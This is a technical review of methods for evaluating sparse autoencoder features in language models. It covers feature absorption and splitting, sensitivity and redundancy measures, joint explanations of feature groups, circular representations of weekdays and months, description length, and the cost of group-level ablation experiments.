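SAE training rewards having few active features. With nesting, both the "mathematics" and "algebra" features are active on an algebra text. With absorption, only the "algebra" feature is active, and the reconstruction is just as good if that feature's direction also includes the "mathematics" direction.

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two usual ways of enforcing sparsity both favour this arrangement. Suppose the mathematics part of an activation vector has length 3 and the algebra part, at right angles to it, has length 4. Two separate features need activations of 3 and 4, for a total of 7, while a single feature pointing along the combined direction needs an activation of 5. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the single feature. A cap on the number of active features does too, because using one feature instead of two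 leaves another free to represent something else.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated absorption on artificial data with four concepts whose directions were at right angles to one another. One concept was present 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made the second concept occur only when the first did, as algebra occurs only with mathematics. The SAE's feature for the first concept stopped firing whenever the second was present, and its feature for the second added the sum of both directions to the reconstruction. The features for the two unrelated concepts were still perfect. Nested concepts can therefore cause absorption even when the data are otherwise ideal for an SAE.

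### Finding absorption with first letters

Testing for absorption in a language model requires a concept whose presence is known for every input. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. Their test works as follows:

1. Give the model a few examples of words with their first letters, then a new word such as "dog", and take the activation vector at that word.
2. Train a probe (a linear classifier) to read the first letter from these vectors. The probe shows that the information is present and gives a direction for each letter.
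3. Find the main feature for each letter. To check for splitting, train a second classifier on the best feature alone, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature improves the classifier a lot, the letter is probably split, and the extra feature counts as a main feature too.
4. Look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which the main features are silent.
5. Ablate the features that are active on such a word. The readout is the logit of the right letter minus the average logit of the other 25. An absorber is a feature with a large effect whose direction includes part of the probe's direction.

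The absorption rate measures how often the main features are silent because an absorber has taken over.

In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81 out of 1. It did not fire on "short", but feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, did. Feature 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity. However, feature 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is when it fires, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

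Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the readout. This could have been due to something else about the word, so Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the feature and ablated it again. The effect disappeared, which shows that feature 1085 was supplying the information about the first letter.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity was not enough to remove it. In sparser dictionaries, the main features were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In less sparse ones, they caught more words but raised more false alarms, and no dictionary matched the probe.

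The test needs labelled data and a probe, and the way words nest under their first letters may not be typical of other concepts. Step 4 also requires that the general feature not fire at all, which excludes what Jin and colleagues call partial absorption, where the general feature fires too weakly and a specific feature makes up the difference.

Absorption is a particular problem for groups assembled from labels. A search for "starts with S" would find feature 6510 but not feature 1085, so ablating the group would leave the model able to spell "short". The group's SAR wouldn't reveal the omission, because the features' effects can add up perfectly even when an important feature is missing.

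### Feature sensitivity

A more general check measures how reliably a feature fires on texts similar to those that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, call this feature sensitivity and describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity. They collect 15 snippets that activate a feature, have a language model write ten similar ones, and count how many of the new snippets activate the feature. If seven do, the sensitivity is 0.7. Like Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, this check needs no verbal explanation of the feature.

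They applied the method to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with a score of at least 0.9 on the usual automated interpretability measure, 82 (about 6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to fire on at least half of the similar texts. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

Generated snippets might fail to activate the feature because the language model wrote poor imitations. To test this, Tian and colleagues showed human judges 62 snippets that had failed, mixed with real activating snippets and unrelated ones. The judges rated 79 per cent of the failed snippets as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real activating snippets.

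Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of a million. The same trend appeared in seven types of SAE. However, the test covers only features that fire fairly often and respond to short snippets, so it excluded 79 per cent of features in the largest dictionaries.

Sensitivity can show that a feature has gaps, but not which other feature fills them. It can also miss a gap, because the language model is given only texts on which the feature fires. If all 15 examples for the "mathematics" feature are about geometry and statistics, the model may write ten more about those topics and none about algebra. Features that are cleanly split or duplicated can have perfect sensitivity.

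### Five criteria for a dictionary

Instead of testing for each fault separately, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from what a dictionary is for. They argue that its features should be atomic interpretable units, the basic pieces to which an explanation assigns credit without breaking them down further. Ideally, features and concepts would match one to one. They derive five criteria from this aim:

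- **Non-redundancy**: no concept has more than one feature.
- **Completeness**: every concept has a feature.
- **Monosemanticity**: no feature represents more than one concept.
- **No dead units**: every feature fires on something.
- **Per-input sparsity**: only a few features fire on any one input.

The last criterion is needed because nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term is clear. The other four depend on the dictionary having the right size. A dictionary with too few features must leave out concepts or combine them, while one with too many must contain dead features or duplicates.

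Standard measurements exist for completeness (reconstruction error), dead units and sparsity. Monosemanticity and redundancy are harder to measure for a whole dictionary because monosemanticity is a property of one feature and redundancy of a pair, so evaluators have to decide how to combine thousands of separate results.

### The averaging problem

The usual way to combine feature scores is a plain average, which counts every feature equally however active it is. In a dictionary of 100 features where 90 score 0.9 and 10 score 0.5, the plain average is 0.86. But if the ten low-scoring features account for 40 per cent of the activation, the average weighted by activation is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The weighted average better describes the features someone would find active on a typical input.

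Zhang and Wang call a feature's share of the activation its dominance. On input *x*, the dominance of feature *i* is

*ρᵢ*(*x*) = |*zᵢ*| / (|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + |*z*₃| + …)

A feature's dominance on an input is its share of the total activation. If only three features are active, at 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These values are then averaged over many inputs. In the dictionaries studied, which had at least 4,000 features each, the ten features that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input. In some dictionaries, ten features supplied more than 30 per cent.

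Their monosemanticity score, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), ranks features by average dominance, divides them into quarters and samples some from each. A language model then gets a feature's explanation and three snippets, one each with low, medium and high activation, and has to order them by activation. The score is the share of trials in which the whole order is right. Guessing would give 17 per cent.

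Ordering the snippets tests whether the explanation captures how strongly the feature responds, which a yes-or-no test does not measure. Zhang and Wang checked this on 80 artificial features. They gave each feature a correct explanation and one that swapped medium and high activation. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

They evaluated more than 600 SAEs. On average, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8 per cent and the rest scored 64.1 per cent. The dominant quarter did worse in 65 per cent of the SAEs. The difference persisted on average when they allowed longer explanations, compared features that fired equally often, or changed the language models that wrote and judged the explanations. But it was not significant for two of the seven types of SAE.

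This gap is much smaller than the one in the example. The unweighted average across the four quarters is about 63.5 per cent, so weighting would lower it by less than 2 points even if the most dominant quarter had all the activation. For the type with the largest gap, the scores rose from 61.5 per cent in the most dominant quarter to 69.9 per cent in the least dominant, and weighting could lower the average by up to 4.4 points.

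Zhang and Wang measure dominance as a share of activation. They describe dominant features as those contributing most to the model's computation, but showing this would require an ablation.

### Features that write the same direction

Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is above 0.7. They use the decoder because it determines what a feature writes, whereas the encoder determines when it fires. If two features had the same encoder direction, they would fire together, and the SAE could reduce total activation by merging them. Ordinary training doesn't similarly discourage two features from writing the same direction at different times.

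Dominant features were also more redundant. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. Their share of redundant partners was above average in 71.5 per cent of the SAEs.

A redundant pair may divide a concept by context, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, feature 41902 fires on "the", and feature 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. In a sample of text, one fired 316 times and the other 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the activation vector on prompts where neither feature was active. Both raised the logit of the same chosen word, by 0.56 and 0.61, and their overall effects were very similar (cosine 0.94). Ablating only one feature would therefore remove the shared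 effect in some contexts and leave it in others.

However, decoder similarity is a poor way to detect absorption. In the artificial example from Chanin and colleagues, the absorbing feature's direction is the sum of two perpendicular directions. If both contribute equally, its similarity to the general feature is 0.71, just above the cutoff. For "short", the similarity to the probe was 0.12 for the absorbing feature and about 0.6 for the main feature. If the first letter is all these two features have in common, the similarity between their directions is only about 0.07, too low for any reasonable cutoff to flag them.

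The two faults are also hard to tell apart by when the features fire. Zhang and Wang looked at pairs of features with similar decoder directions and found that 21.5 per cent fired at largely separate positions, as expected from sharding. In another 15.3 per cent, one feature fired mostly where the other did, which they consider compatible with absorption. But when absorption is complete, the general feature never fires where the specific one does, so the pair would also fire at separate positions.

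### Should each concept have one feature?

The one-to-one ideal is reasonable for unrelated concepts but ambiguous when concepts nest. Separate features for algebra and geometry are redundant if the list of concepts contains only "mathematics", but if it contains only the branches, a general "mathematics" feature represents several concepts and so isn't monosemantic. A list with every level avoids both problems, but then a text about quadratic equations should activate features for mathematics, algebra and quadratic equations. Optimizing for sparsity on each input discourages this and also causes absorption.

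Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a list of concepts at a stated level of detail, and acknowledge that nobody can observe the whole list for a real language model. Their framework can therefore assess a dictionary once someone has chosen the level of detail, but it can't determine the right level, which depends on the purpose. For example, separate features for "l" and "L" are useful for studying capitalization but a nuisance for studying first letters.

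For nested concepts, a better requirement would be that each feature fires wherever its description says it should, even if the dictionary has several features for the same concept. A feature that fires on all words starting with a capital L would meet this requirement if that is how it is described, but a feature described as "words starting with S" would fail if it ignored "short".

### Checking pairs first

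*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding incoherent splits, in which the boundary between two features is arbitrary. It looks for these splits before judging any single explanation. The order matters because both features in an incoherent pair can have accurate explanations.

The tool selects pairs of features whose decoder directions have a similarity of at least 0.40 and shows the texts that activate each one side by side. A person judges whether the two features represent meaningful parts of a concept. After enough judgements, a classifier predicts them for the remaining pairs. Features in incoherent pairs are then set aside, and the person judges whether the explanations of the other features fit. If an explanation doesn't fit, the person decides whether it missed a pattern or the feature has no clear pattern.

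Three researchers used the tool on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. One of them noticed that feature 13143 fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. The second feature's explanation, "references to 'state'", was accurate, and the researcher saw the problem only by comparing the two features.

Such cases seemed rare. In their final results, the researchers found 57, 18 and 42 incoherently split features, less than half a per cent of the dictionary. They considered 45 to 51 per cent of features well explained and 43 to 46 per cent too noisy to have a clear pattern.

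The low counts probably miss many incoherent splits. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. Each researcher's results included only 23 to 44 per cent of the incoherently split features in that set. Most of the labels in those results came from the classifier, which was much less accurate than the researchers' own judgements. Averaged over all five categories, the F1 score was 0.60 to 0.65 for the researchers' own labels and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The reference set contains many difficult cases, so the classifier may do better on the rest of the dictionary. The tool also treats every pair below the similarity cutoff as coherent unless the user lowers the cutoff, so it would probably overlook a pair like "starts with S" and "short".

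### Training against these faults

Jin and colleagues tried to prevent splitting and absorption by changing how the SAE is trained. Ordinary sparsity penalties are computed separately on each input, so they don't measure whether the same feature represents a concept on every input. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in each of two texts. The penalty is the same whether one feature represents the concept in both texts or a different feature represents it in each, because either way a single feature is active at 1 on each text.

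Their method, C²R (Cross-sample Consistency Regularization), adds a penalty calculated over a whole batch of inputs. It pairs each feature with the one whose decoder direction is most similar. It squares each feature's activations, adds them up over the batch and takes the square root, then adds the results for the pair. In the example, this sum is √(1 + 1) = 1.41 if one feature handles both texts, and 1 + 1 = 2 if two features handle one each. The method multiplies the sum by the square of the similarity between the two directions, so it puts almost no pressure on unrelated features to merge.

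Jin and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B, five times with each method. They tested their own method, an ordinary SAE, OrtSAE (which pushes decoder directions apart) and Matryoshka SAEs (in which smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation vector by themselves).

| Training method | Absorption rate | Features per letter | Average similarity to nearest feature | Interpretability score |
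|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Batch TopK) | 0.191 | 1.096 | 0.333 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.058 | 0.104 | 0.930 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.067 | 0.187 | 0.931 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.038 | 0.099 | 0.931 |

C²R reduced absorption by about two thirds without making the reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs reduced it further, but their reconstructions were slightly worse. On Llama-3-8B, C²R lowered the absorption rate from 0.147 to 0.041. On Qwen3-8B, the absorption rate was below 0.01 even with ordinary training. The evidence on splitting is weaker, because there was little splitting to begin with and the differences were within the variation between runs.

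The automated interpretability scores were almost identical for all four methods, even though the absorption rate varied fivefold. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues removed the weighting by similarity, so that the penalty also applied to unrelated features. The interpretability score rose to 0.987, but reconstruction became much worse, and the average similarity between neighbouring features rose to 0.433. They warn that even with the weighting, C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are similar.

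## How is one explanation of several features tested?

Suppose a dictionary has a separate feature for each day of the week, and someone describes all seven with one phrase. The phrase could make any of four claims about the group:

| Claim | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The members share a topic | "the calendar" | Whether people can tell members from outsiders |
| The group covers a concept | "any day of the week" | Whether at least one member fires wherever the concept occurs, and nowhere else |
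| The members combine logically | "a day and a time together mean an appointment" | Whether the concept occurs where the stated combination fires |
| The members represent one quantity | "position in the week" | Whether their activations follow the quantity, and whether changing them together changes the model's answer |

Researchers designed most of the available tests for single features or neurons, so some of these claims have hardly been tested on groups.

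### Unions and logical combinations

For a union, the group counts as active on a text if any member fires there. Suppose the group is active on 100 texts, and the explanation matches 90 of them and 30 others. Its recall, the share of active texts that it matches, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of its matches that are active, is 90/120, or 75 per cent. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of texts that are both active and matched by the number that are either:

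IoU = 90 / (100 + 30) = 0.69

Precision is easy to overestimate because a small random sample rarely includes the errors, as with the "mathematics" feature. If the 100 active texts come from a collection of 10,000, a random sample of 100 inactive texts would contain, on average, only about 0.3 of the 30 wrong matches. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar weakness in an early automated score that depended mostly on recall. One feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored well.

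IoU can also be high when the explanation doesn't fit one of the members. If one feature fires on 80 of the 100 texts and another on the remaining 20, an explanation that matches only the first feature's texts scores 0.80. Calculating recall separately for each member would reveal this, since recall would be 100 per cent for the first and 0 for the second.

A claim about what features mean in combination should be compared with the texts where all of them fire, rather than the texts where any of them fires. Suppose a "star" feature fires on 200 texts, a "coffee" feature on 150, and both on 40. The explanation "Starbucks" matches 36 of those 40, plus 4 texts where neither feature fires. Its IoU is 36/44, or 0.82, with the texts where both fire, but 36/314, or 0.11, with the texts where either fires.

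Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used IoU to explain single neurons with logical formulas. They used images in which people had labelled concepts such as "water", "river" and "blue", and counted a neuron as active wherever its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They searched for the concepts with the highest IoU, joined them to others with AND, OR or NOT, kept the ten best formulas and repeated the process. One resulting formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

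For neurons in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 when explanations used one concept to 0.099 when they could combine up to ten. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", but a longer formula showed that it responded to sports grounds in general. However, a better fit doesn't guarantee a coherent concept. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 31 per cent fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

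Later work refined the method but still explained one neuron at a time. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) finds formulas for separate ranges of a neuron's activation, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) looks for the formula with the highest possible IoU.

The same search could work for a group, using the texts on which any member fires, but a high score would be too easy to get. If each weekday feature has an accurate label, "Monday OR Tuesday OR Wednesday…" will fit those texts almost perfectly but add nothing to the separate labels. A joint explanation is useful only if it is simpler than that list.

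### A test of feature families

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) scored joint explanations of this simpler kind in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on embeddings (one vector per text) of more than 420,000 abstracts in astronomy and computer science. They then grouped features into families based on how often the features fired together. Each family had a general parent feature and more specific children. GPT-4o wrote one description of each family, based on its members' descriptions, and predicted which abstracts would activate the family.

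Across six SAEs, the median family size ranged from five to seven features. Median F1 ranged from 0.73 to 0.86, and the median correlation between predicted and actual activation ranged from 0.59 to 0.76. (The explanation with an IoU of 0.69 has an F1 of 0.82.) Only features whose own explanations had scored at least 0.8 on both measures could join a family. The joint explanations therefore seem somewhat less accurate than the individual ones, even though a stronger model made the predictions for families than for single features.

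The parent may account for much of a family's score. If it fires whenever any child does, the union is the set of texts that activate the parent, so an accurate description of the parent is enough to score well. The main results also include no random families for comparison, whereas Patel and colleagues included random groups when they tested joint descriptions of supernodes.

O'Neill and colleagues also changed the activations of a whole family in the embedding of a search query. A language model compared the search results before and after, and picked which of five concepts had become stronger or weaker. It was about as accurate for families as for single features. Lowering a family's activations worked better than rewriting the query in words, but raising them did not. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that strengthening a general concept doesn't require activating all its specific cases.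 A union explanation covers texts on which at least one member fires, so it may not predict what happens when someone activates every member at once.

### Shared topics

Intruder detection tests the weaker claim that the group's members have something recognisable in common. It comes from research on topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. In 2009, Chang and colleagues showed people several words from one topic, mixed with one outsider, and asked them to find the outsider. Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test applies the same idea to single SAE features, using snippets of text instead of words.

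In their version, the four genuine snippets activate the feature about equally strongly, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. They highlight the active tokens in the genuine snippets and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder, so that the highlighting doesn't reveal the answer. People found the intruder 78 per cent of the time when the genuine snippets came from the top tenth of activation strengths, well above their overall average.

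Testing a cluster this way would require using features as the items, four from the cluster and one from outside it. An experimenter could represent each feature by its description or by texts that activate it. Descriptions are quicker to compare, but an inaccurate one could make a member of the cluster look like the intruder. Texts avoid this problem but are harder to judge when a feature activates for several unrelated reasons.

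The choice of outsider would determine how specific the test is. A feature for closing brackets is easy to tell apart from four weekday features, so passing that test shows very little. A feature for months would be a better outsider, because it tests whether the group is about weekdays or about the calendar in general. If the cluster contained only Monday to Friday, the "Saturday" feature would also be useful, because difficulty rejecting it would reveal a gap in the cluster. Small clusters are harder to test, since a cluster of five has only five sets of four members.

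It is easy to build a faulty trial even when testing a single feature. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies intruder detection to features of a protein model. In 5.8 per cent of 5,640 trials, the feature also fired somewhere in the supposed intruder. The judge was also right more often when the intruder came last (40 per cent) than when it came first (28 per cent). If the items were features, an experimenter would need to check that the outsider feature doesn't fire on the same texts as the group's members.

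Paulo and Belrose's results are all for single features. The closest tests on groups are the ones described earlier for crosscoder clusters and supernodes, but in those a language model had to pick out a member of the group instead of an intruder.

*SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) uses a feature's neighbours to check its label. For each feature, the method finds the features with the most similar descriptions and those that most often fire in the same passages, then compares the two rankings. On Gemma-2-9B, the best version of the resulting score correlated at 0.66 with expert ratings, compared with 0.47 for fuzzing. On Llama-3.1-8B, fuzzing did slightly better, at 0.59 compared with 0.56. Agreement between the two rankings would also be some evidence that a cluster has a shared topic. However, Mercorio and colleagues point out that features can fire together without having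 similar meanings, as with a verb and its object.

### Quantities with more than one dimension

"Position in the week" describes something that several features might represent together but none represents alone. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when such a quantity is more than a collection of simpler ones. They consider every way of rotating and shifting the activations, and call the quantity reducible if any of them splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

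- **Separable**: the two parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
- **Mixture**: the two parts are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates are dependent and usually both nonzero. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts under any rotation, and it is 0 if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around zero along some direction. If each weekday had its own perpendicular direction and all were equally common, six of the seven would be at zero along Monday's direction, so the index would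 be 6/7, or 0.86. If the days were the corners of a regular heptagon, a narrow band could contain at most two of them, so the index would be 2/7, or 0.29.

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues clustered GPT-2's SAE features by the similarity of their decoder directions, reconstructed the activations from each cluster alone, and calculated both indices on two-dimensional projections. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, although the months cluster fell to 105th when the two indices were combined differently. The researchers didn't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

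One possible reason is that similar directions aren't always enough to identify a group. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two ways an SAE can represent a curve, using either a few features that fire together everywhere on it or many features that each cover a short stretch. They found that real SAEs mix the two, with redundant features that overlap. They therefore look for groups whose members fire together unusually often or unusually rarely. They also give a direct test of whether a small group captures the whole curve. The same few features must reconstruct every point on it to within a chosen error.

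### Changing a quantity as a whole

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They found the plane containing the circle in the activation vector at "Monday", replaced the vector's two coordinates in that plane with those of another day, and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this moved the model towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did.

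The plane from an SAE cluster worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was higher than the old one's by an average of 2.01 with the SAE plane and 2.58 with the fitted plane. The two coordinates together are therefore enough to determine which day the model uses.

Finding that a model represents months in a circle doesn't show that it does month arithmetic by moving around the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle but does the arithmetic in base 10. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

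The points between the days on the circle may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reported similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

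Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway along the circle towards a neighbouring day. The model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt was uncertain between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it.

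"Day of the week" is therefore a better explanation of this circle than "time within the week". A test for irreducibility would not decide between these explanations, because seven separate points on a circle can pass it. Gupta and colleagues studied only this circle and note that concepts with continuous values, such as colour, might behave differently.

### Description length

Description length measures how simple an explanation is. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE's feature activations as a message from which someone else could reconstruct the activation vector. The number of bits needed is at most about

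*L*₀ × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

where *L*₀ is the number of active features, *D* is the size of the dictionary and *B* is the number of bits used for each activation. Stating which feature fires takes log₂ *D* bits, and stating how strongly takes *B*.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per activation, this comes to 65 × (14.6 + 7), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the original vector at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would then be active, but identifying it would take about 1,999 bits and sending its activation another 7, for a total of 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 because they multiply 1,999 by 7 instead of adding them. With the correct total, the SAE still has the shortest description, but by a smaller margin,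 and it loses some information that the other two keep.

The same calculation can show whether features are worth treating as a group. Suppose two features always fire together to give a position on a circle. Listing them separately takes 43.2 bits (2 × 21.6), while naming the pair once and giving two activations takes 28.6 bits (14.6 + 14).

It can also show when a combination deserves its own feature. Suppose A and B are each present on 10 per cent of inputs. An SAE could have one feature for each, or three features that never fire together, for A alone, B alone and both. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate the description length in this case from how unpredictable each feature's firing is:

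| | Both present on 1% of inputs | Both present on 8% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two features: average number active | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Three features: average number active | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Two features: description length | 0.94 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Three features: description length | 0.95 bits | 0.69 bits |

Sparsity favours three features in both cases, but description length favours them only when A and B usually occur together.

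Description length doesn't involve words or the model's output, so a short description can still be hard to understand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses description length only to measure conciseness. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together should be approximately the sum of their separate explanations. For example, "big", "blue" and "ball" add up to "big blue ball". Without this property, someone might have to learn a special meaning for each of the more than 300 million pairs in a dictionary of 25,000 features.

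Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that an ordinary SAE meets this requirement because its decoder only adds up directions, so people can understand the effect of changing one feature without considering the others. This is true of the effect on the activation vector, but not necessarily of the effect on the readout. The requirement fails whenever a feature's effect depends on which other features are active. In the OR gate, removing either feature alone doesn't change the readout, but removing both lowers it by 4. In PolySAE, the decoder itself breaks the requirement, because some of its directions contribute only when several features are active.

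Groups of features can sometimes be explained separately even when the features within each group cannot. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for trees of features, in which a specific feature can fire only if a more general one does, and treat each tree as one multi-dimensional feature. Features that form an OR gate could likewise share a single explanation, such as "either of these features is enough". An experimenter could check whether two such groups can be explained separately by testing whether their effects on the readout are additive.

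## What makes a group-level evaluation pipeline hard to build?

In a group-level evaluation, an experimenter chooses the features, the prompts and an intervention, runs the model on many subsets of each group, fits the effects, writes explanations, has a judge score them and combines the results. Mistakes in early steps affect the final result. For instance, measuring the interactions in a group accurately doesn't make up for a poor choice of group.

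### Choosing the group

A dictionary of 16,384 features contains more than 10⁵⁴ possible groups of 16, so an evaluation needs a way to pick a few. Researchers usually rank features by how closely their activations follow a behaviour, using a correlation or a linear probe, and then ablate or steer the highest-ranked ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests whether such rankings predict the intervention's effects.

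One of their examples shows how the prediction can fail. Suppose two coordinates of the activation vector always have the same value, but only the second affects the output. A probe fitted to the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, which suggests that raising that coordinate by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising it has no effect. More generally, with ordinary prompts we can see only how the model responds to the activations they produce. Guo and colleagues prove that two models can respond identically to all of these activations but differ when an intervention moves the activation in a new direction.

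Guo and colleagues compared the probe's predictions with attribution, the gradient-based estimate described earlier, averaged over prompts. Their experiments covered eleven tasks in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model. They selected candidate features with FDFI, a feature-importance method that accounts for dependence between features. When they steered these features, the attribution was typically only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of the effect the probe implied.

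They also ablated single features. The gradient predicted the direction of change correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe. The probe did worse than chance because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change whenever the feature was inactive there, and those predictions counted as wrong. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem but still overestimated the effects.

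Guo and colleagues then chose groups of up to ten features on one set of prompts and ablated each group on other prompts. They did this for 28 combinations of model and task, comparing groups chosen by attribution with groups chosen in five other ways. The last column gives the average difference in effect, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability:

| Other way of choosing | Attribution group had the larger effect | Average difference |
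|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 28 of 28 | 0.95 |
| Rank test | 28 of 28 | 0.93 |
| Probe coefficient | 28 of 28 | 1.06 |
| Difference between class averages | 24 of 28 | 0.72 |
| FDFI | 23 of 28 | 0.49 |

So gradients are much better than correlations for finding groups with large effects. But the attribution rule picks the features with the largest sum of individually estimated effects, which assumes that the effects add up. It favours features that push the output in the same direction, and it scores both features in an OR gate as zero when both are active, because their slopes are then zero.

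The summed estimates can also mispredict the effect of ablating the group they are used to select. On the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the estimates for one group of ten features implied that ablating all ten would raise the log-probability of "Italian" by 0.316 standard deviations, but ablating them lowered it by 0.066. Ablating one of the ten alone raised it by 0.017, close to the estimated 0.019. The features seem to interact, but Guo and colleagues give a separate ablation for only that one, so some of the other individual estimates may also have been wrong.

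A sensible procedure uses correlations to make a shortlist, gradients to rank it, and joint ablations on new prompts to make the final choice. To find OR gates, the experimenter can repeat the gradient step with a random half of the shortlist removed, using averaged slopes as Marks and colleagues did. A member of an OR gate then gets credit whenever its partner is removed.

### Choosing the prompts

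Prompts can differ in ways unrelated to the group. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the prompts for a task, most of a typical probe coefficient came from differences between prompts with different answers or lengths. They therefore compared only prompts with the same answer and number of tokens. This left at most eleven test prompts in each set, which is one reason their steering edits almost always pointed in directions that the prompts didn't cover.

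The experimenter must also decide whether to use the same group for every prompt. Ma and colleagues choose the 16 most active features on each prompt, so every removal changes something. But the groups for two prompts may then have few features in common, and the results don't describe a group that stays the same across prompts. With a fixed group, some features may be inactive on a given prompt, and removing them changes nothing. If only two of the 16 are active, the 65,536 subsets amount to four different interventions. An experimenter studying a fixed group should look for prompts that activate most of it, and report how common such prompts are in ordinary text.

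The choice of which tokens to intervene on also matters. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the last-token probe implied little or no effect for about a third of the FDFI-selected features, even though their estimated ablation effects were not negligible. Almost none of these features ever fired on the last token, so an experiment that intervened only there would have missed them.

### Paying for the subsets

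Every subset needs its own run of the model. Ma and colleagues use 384 subsets per prompt, so evaluating 100 groups on 100 prompts each would take 3.84 million runs. Their main comparison used 1,000 prompts in each of 18 settings and took about 6.9 million runs.

Controls multiply the cost. The times below assume a graphics processor that completes 50 runs a second:

| Evaluation | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
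| 100 groups, 100 prompts, 384 subsets | 3.84 million | 21 hours |
| With a matched random group for each group | 7.68 million | 43 hours |
| With a second replacement value as well | 15.36 million | 3.6 days |
| With two retrained SAEs as well | 46.08 million | 10.7 days |

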